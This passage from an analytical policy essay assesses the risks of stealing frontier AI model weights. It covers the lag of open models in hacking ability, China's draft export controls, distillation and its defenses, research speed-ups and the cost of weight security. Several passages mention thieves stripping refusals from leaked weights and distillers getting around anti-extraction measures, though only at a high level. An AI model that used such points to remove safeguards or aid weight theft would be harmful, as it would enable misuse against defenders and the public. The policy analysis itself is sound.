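| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, although poor hosting of the open models may have exaggerated the difference. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. DSHR (2026), in *Distilling The Moat*, expects the lag to shrink, because open models that are already close to closed ones need fewer of the closed models' answers to catch up.

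AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, for defensive work, fits this idea. A thief who steals such a model on the day it is released can start using it at the same time as the defenders.

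Suppose defenders need D months to prepare for a new model, and an open-weight model matches it after L months. Without a theft, they remain exposed for D − L months, or not at all if they finish before the open model arrives. After a theft on the first day, they are exposed for all D months. The theft therefore adds the smaller of the two numbers:

extra exposure = min(D, L)

With a lag of six months, this gives:

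| Months defenders need | Exposed without theft | Exposed after theft | Added by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 24 | 18 | 24 | 6 |

The objection is correct that the lag limits what theft can add. But it is weakest for defenders who work quickly, because they would have been ready in time if nobody had stolen the model. An organization that takes two years to replace old equipment is exposed for a long time whether or not the model is stolen. The calculation also assumes that the theft happens on release day. Someone who steals a model three months before its release gets three more months, which the published lags leave out because they count from release dates.

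Preparation is also harder than the calculation implies, because fixing a flaw can reveal it. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Attackers can do this with a free model. A stolen flagship would help more with undiscovered flaws, which have no published fix to learn from.

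These measurements cover hacking and general ability, and AISI cautions against applying its result to anything else. In biology, defenses such as vaccines and better disease surveillance can take years, so theft could add the whole lag between closed and open models to the time attackers have before those defenses are ready. However, a biological weapons project may take longer than six months, and by then the plotters might have an equally good open model.

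### Would the lag grow?

The objection holds only if somebody keeps publishing strong models with weak safeguards. Chinese companies have published many of these models, but several became more cautious in autumn 2026. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the reporters Ding and Anderson. On 16 November, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, though it promised smaller versions soon (*Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, The Straits Times).

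Alibaba's decision may have little to do with hacking. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, reports that the company had been withholding the weights of its best models since Qwen3-Max in September 2025, and links this to its cloud revenue targets. Whatever the motive, a flagship model that outsiders can't download doesn't shorten the lag.

The Chinese government may also restrict publication. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The effect of this ban would depend largely on how officials apply it, since any strong programming model can help to attack a network. The draft would also ban exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Boston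 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

Other advanced models would need a license. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the license requirement would cover the weights of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations, which no released Chinese model is thought to have reached.
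- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, as four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's ten best on some measure, which officials could interpret very broadly.

China's proposed AI export controls fall well short of a ban on open-weight models. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. Exports of open-source technology could qualify for automatic licenses, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A consultant quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) pointed out that an export control usually isn't an export ban. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the final version could be stricter or looser.

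The draft leaves out access through APIs, websites and apps, according to RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026). If licenses did become hard to get, Chinese companies could therefore keep their weights at home and sell answers abroad, as American developers do. Foreign criminals would then face filters and account checks on those models too, and the Chinese weights would become more attractive to steal.

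So far, the caution has had little visible effect on what people can download. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November. According to Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, the company removed dangerous material from the training data and said this lowered the model's hacking ability by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 33 for its predecessor. If both numbers refer to that test, the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement that would otherwise have occurred. Moonshot's team concluded that better programming data had also made the model better at hacking.

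Independent tests by Artificial Analysis also ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models for hacking, and it refused none of the questions on safety grounds. Moonshot says Anthropic's Mythos 5 is only three points ahead on an important benchmark. Mythos 5 was already in use in June, so the lag on that one test was about five months, no longer than before.

### Sale and publication

The people best able to steal a flagship model may have the least need to remove its safeguards. A state intelligence service has trained hackers and weapons scientists, and it can download models that seldom refuse. A Chinese service could also ask a domestic developer for a version that never refuses. A stolen American model would give it more capability and let it hide its use from the American company. A small group with no experts would gain far more from a strong model that answers every question, but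 it can't steal one. As long as a stolen model stays with a state, theft probably adds less to misuse than the model's strength, missing safeguards and secret use suggest.

A sale would weaken this protection. Banerjee expects only countries competing in AI to buy the weights themselves, but the thief could instead sell use of the model or, like the ten-person startup, sell tools built with it. Hacking groups already pay tens of thousands of dollars for such software. These customers don't need the skill to steal the model or the hardware to run it, though the seller can see what they do and could limit it.

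If the thief published the weights, almost all of the protection would disappear. The lag for that model would fall to zero, and people with no connection to the thief would remove its refusals and compress it to run on cheaper machines. Hardware would still be an obstacle for the poorest users. Defenders would at least know that the model had leaked, which they might never learn if a state kept it secret. The developer could also give them the same model to prepare with.

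Besides suffering diplomatic damage, a government that published the weights would lose its exclusive use of the model. Banerjee adds that the developer would probably tighten its security, so the government might not be able to steal from it again. An ideologically motivated employee may not care about these consequences, and so could cause more misuse than a far more capable state service.

The developer could do little to reverse the leak. ARTEX's author withdrew its code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but the program kept spreading through copies and a commercial edition. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control consoles exposed on the internet. A flagship model's weights are much larger and more expensive to use, so they would spread more slowly, but a few surviving copies would keep them available.

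## What the differences change in a race

In a race between developers or states, being ahead is itself an advantage. A company with the best model can charge more for it, and a state with the best model can search a rival's networks for flaws before the rival has an equally good tool for finding them. Distillation shortens a follower's lag, but the follower has to repeat it with each new model. Theft removes the lag in a day, but the lag grows again unless the thief can keep improving the stolen model.

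### Measuring the lead

The usual yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is larger when the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones more sharply. Epoch AI fits these numbers so that a model's expected score on a benchmark is close to

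1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly eight points apart.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A difference of a few percent in benchmark scores can look trivial but represent months of work when both sides score near the top of a test. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 6% in June 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) acknowledged that newer American models could restore some of the lead. On the Epoch index,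 scaling01 put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

Those figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A follower who steals the weights saves the time it would otherwise have needed to reach the leader's current model, which can be much longer if the leader has just made a large jump. From the trends in July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, or 8.6 months after if Moonshot kept to its own trend. Anthropic's employees had the model six weeks before launch, so a thief who took the weights then could have gained those six weeks as well.

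How long the gap lasts also depends on the skill. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that by September, five months after the launch of Mythos Preview, Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview could. For a state that wanted only that skill, stealing Mythos Preview at launch would have saved five months.

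### A year after a theft

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the best score rises by 15 points a year, slightly faster than Epoch AI's figure. The lead is then worth 7.5 points. A follower steals the leader's best model and draws level. If the follower goes on to improve the stolen model by r points a year, the leader's advantage after t years is

(15 − r) × t

| Leader's advantage, in points | At the theft | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
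|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, follower keeps pace | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Theft, then 0 points a year | 0 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 15 |
| Theft, then 10 points a year | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Theft, then 15 points a year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A follower who can't improve the stolen model is six months behind again after six months, and a year behind after twelve. In practice, the follower would probably keep developing its own models, which would match the stolen one after six months and stay 7.5 points behind the leader from then on. In that case, the theft lowers the leader's average advantage over the year only from 7.5 points to about 5.6. If the follower can improve the stolen model by 10 points a year, the average falls to 2.5, and the gap takes 18 months to return to 7.5 points.

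By scaling01's estimates, Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.AI 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. Both Chinese companies kept up this pace while stronger American models were available to learn from. A thief that had drawn level would have nothing better to copy until the leader's next release, so it seems likely to gain closer to 10 points a year and fall behind, rather than stay level, unless its resources matched the leader's.

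Converting points to months gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones in 2026, with an average gap of 8 points, but at a rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. Progress comes in jumps, and weights stolen just before a jump lose much of their value within weeks.

A distiller can't catch up through imitation, even briefly, because collecting answers and training on them takes time. The Alibaba campaign lasted about six weeks. If training then took three months, the student would be ready four and a half months after the campaign began. By then the teacher would be at least that old, and the student would probably still be less capable.

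### How much of the lead distillation recovers

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how far behind Chinese developers would be without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the calculation. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and on past trends this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation takes back about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares this with giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison fits if the lead grows with the logarithm of the computing advantage:

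13 × log 4 / log 16 = 6.5 months

The estimate relies partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, and ChinaTalk itself calls such evidence scarce. It also points out that a follower saves money in other ways, such as waiting until last year's training data and reinforcement learning tasks are cheap. It says trailing the leader is probably worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total, and it adds about two months to the American lead because developers hold models internally before releasing them.

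CNAS worries that distillation gets around the insider-threat programs and other defenses that American companies have built to protect their weights. In its view, one successful distillation campaign can help the whole Chinese industry, because other companies can freely distill from the resulting student model. The teacher model's answers also come from American servers, which leaves the Chinese developers' chips free for other work.

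Sokhansanj thinks this goes beyond the evidence. He asks whether distillation meaningfully advances models near the frontier or mostly helps smaller ones, and wants the government's testing institute, CAISI, to find out before Congress adopts stronger measures. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that losing access to American models wouldn't hamper Chinese developers much. DeepSeek has shown that reinforcement learning can produce a reasoning model without any examples of reasoning, though less efficiently. Chinese experts could also write those examples, as experts already do for American companies, though that would cost more than distillation.

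Nathan Lambert takes a position between these in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thinks the benefits of distillation are very uneven and can be massive for a skill that the distiller has no complete training process for. If so, distillation would help a company entering a new field more than one that already trains well in it.

New defenses may help settle the dispute. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that hiding reasoning and checking for extraction have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around these defenses. If the defenses hold, the Chinese lag should grow toward 13 months if the Institute for Progress is right, and change little if the skeptics are. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as a possible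 upper figure but attributes the pressure to chip controls as well as the crackdown on distillation, so even a longer lag wouldn't clearly show which side is right.

Stopping distillation would also make the weights more tempting to steal, so a developer that manages it has more reason to protect them. If the lag grew to 13 months, a theft would initially gain the thief about 16 points instead of 7.5. As CNAS says, distillation can bypass weight security, but only to the extent that distillation works.

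### Stealing a model that speeds up research

Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that its developer uses internally, if the model speeds up AI research. He imagines a future GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast. A state that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, which he thinks would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader.

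In the index example, a fivefold speed-up would raise the leader's progress from 15 to 75 points a year. The table shows the leader's advantage one year later, assuming that the leader releases nothing new to distill and that a follower with the stolen model would gain 10 points a year without any speed-up.

| Follower | Follower's progress, points a year | Leader's advantage after a year |
|---|---|---|
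| No theft | 15 | 67.5 |
| Theft, research twice as fast | 20 | 55 |
| Theft, research five times as fast | 50 | 25 |

The kind of model stolen matters, though nobody knows whether the index would be meaningful at such speeds. In the earlier example, a follower advancing at 10 points a year was only 2.5 points better off twelve months after the theft. Here, the follower is 42.5 points better off if it can use the model fully, and 12.5 points better off if chips or staff limit the speed-up to a factor of two.

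Even in the best case, stealing the weights doesn't put the follower ahead, because the leader has the same model. The leapfrog Banerjee describes would also require something else, such as the leader stopping to do safety work while the thief carried on. The stolen copy would fall behind quickly, too. At 75 points a year, the leader gains another 7.5 points in about five weeks, so a thief who wanted to stay close would have to keep stealing.

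Some AI safety researchers want much stronger security before models reach this point. They argue that a developer whose research runs ten times as fast needs weight security that would probably defeat a top-priority operation by the Chinese state, followed soon by similar protection for its research methods. How urgent this is depends on what runs ten times as fast. If half of a project consists of thinking and programming and the other half of waiting for experiments, a model that does only the first half ten times as fast speeds up the project by

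1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

Ten times as much research labor could leave the race largely unchanged, but if the model made research progress ten times faster, a few weeks' access to it would be extremely valuable.

Public evidence from 2026 suggests that leading companies have so far made real but modest gains from using AI in their own research. In April, Epoch AI judged the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. That judgment predates Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, so the gains may already be larger.

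Followers also have models that can help with research. CNAS notes that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. According to scaling01, K3 matched Fable 5 at the frontier on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. In ChinaTalk's view, programming by AI agents is the area where Chinese developers have learned most from American models and come closest to them. A distiller can see a model's tool calls and code even when its reasoning is hidden, and can check the code by running tests.

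This weakens Banerjee's case for stealing today's models, because a follower can already download a model that is good at research programming. The case becomes strong if an internal model can do parts of research that published models can't, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, and if its developer keeps it off the market.

### How many copies could a follower run?

A model speeds up research by working on many tasks at once, which takes chips. In the earlier server example, eight chips could run 38 agents of the compressed trillion-parameter model. The table assumes that the leader has 16 times as many chips as the follower and that each side uses a tenth of its chips to run agents. The totals are only illustrative.

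| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 1,600,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips for agents | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| Eight-chip servers | 20,000 | 1,250 |
| Research agents | 760,000 | 47,500 |

The follower's 47,500 agents would still far outnumber the researchers at any AI laboratory, so a shortage of chips wouldn't make the theft useless. The follower could run far fewer agents with a larger model. scaling01 repeats a rumor that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. One compressed copy of a model that size would need five of these servers, so the follower could run fewer than 10,000 agents.

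Experiments are probably the tighter limit. Epoch AI says most of an AI laboratory's computing budget already goes to them. In the example, both sides have about two chips left for every agent, but the leader can run 16 times as many experiments. The thief would get equally good ideas but could test far fewer of them. Epoch AI considers computing the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in it.

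The ratio of 16 compares individual laboratories, and a state could narrow the gap by pooling its chips. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China had 14%, a ratio of just over five. A Chinese national project with a stolen model would be at less of a disadvantage than any one Chinese company.

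Much of the computing that Chinese companies use isn't in China, though. According to 80,000 Hours, they get more American chips by renting them in other countries than in any other way. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them, then fly home with it. If those servers were like the ones in the table, they could run 11,400 agents. But a state that wanted to keep a theft secret might hesitate to put the stolen weights in a foreign data center, and Washington could cut off the rental.

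Export controls on chips and weight security support each other. The controls reduce how much a thief can do with a stolen model and how quickly the thief can improve on it. They do less to prevent uses that need only a few running copies of the model, such as an attack on a particular network.

### What security costs the leader

A developer can protect its weights by letting fewer employees handle them, dividing projects so that nobody knows everything, and checking whatever leaves the data center. Each can slow research. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, says a company couldn't accept security that slowed its research by half or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. He also thinks that some traditional measures, such as requiring everyone to have a security clearance, would exclude the foreign researchers American developers depend on.

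In the index example, if the leader slows down by half, it loses 7.5 points in a year, as much as its entire lead. With a 10% slowdown, it loses 1.5 points by the end of the year, or an average of 0.75 over the year. If a follower who advances at 10 points a year steals the model early, the leader loses an average of 5 points over the same period. The 10% slowdown is therefore worth it if it reduces the chance of such a theft by more than 15 percentage points. For a follower who can't improve the stolen model, the threshold is 40 percentage points. These figures leave out misuse, which could justify much more security, and any help the follower loses when the leader slows down.

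Brundage concludes that weights are worth protecting anyway, because they are easier to guard than most of what a laboratory knows. A researcher can pass on a new training method in a sentence or two, while the weights take up terabytes. Most employees can do their work by querying the model, without access to the file. A data center can limit how quickly data leaves it and require several people to approve any transfer of weights. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing such systems.

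He also argues that weight security still has a point despite distillation. He says that even if DeepSeek trained R1 partly on OpenAI's o1, R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, and that some attackers would still want the original model.

Some skeptics believe that no company would accept the isolation and control over suppliers needed to stop a state's best spies, and that developers should prepare for what happens after a theft. Brundage doesn't claim that his plan would be easy, and he wrote it in early 2025, when models were much weaker. But even imperfect security can help a good deal in a race, because delaying a theft by six months would leave the thief with an older model.

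### Would secure weights speed up the race?

Better weight security could make states race harder. If the loser can simply steal the winner's model, winning isn't worth as much and losing isn't as bad. Suppose that sole possession of the best model is worth 100 to a state, sharing it with a rival is worth 50, and being without it is worth nothing. If the loser has a probability q of stealing the model, the winner can expect 100 − 50q and the loser 50q. The difference, which is what a state gains by winning rather than losing, is

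100 × (1 − q)

With an 80% chance of theft, the difference is 20. If better security reduces the chance to 20%, the difference rises to 80, and both states have more reason to hurry.

This argument assumes that a theft makes the two sides permanently equal. A follower with fewer chips would probably fall behind again within a year or two, so the leader keeps much of its prize even when its weights are easy to steal. American developers also compete with each other for customers, and would continue to do so no matter what a foreign state could steal. The argument may apply better to governments deciding whether to start a crash program.

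A leader can slow down safely only if its lead is large enough to absorb the delay. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes at length an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes this argument. He writes that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and that a large lead provides "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". A six-month lead provides little of that room if a rival can erase it overnight by stealing the leader's weights.

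Theft matters even more if developers slow down by delaying releases. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies keep building models but hold each one back for six more months of safety testing. Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each model, so the balance might hardly change. But thieves could target the model during those six months, when stealing it would be the only way to copy it. The delay would therefore preserve the lead only if the developer could also protect the weights.

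This seems to be the stronger argument for a leader that intends to slow down, but a leader that doesn't could use the same security to race with less fear of theft. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI, because people who fear losing to China keep finding new evidence that it is catching up.
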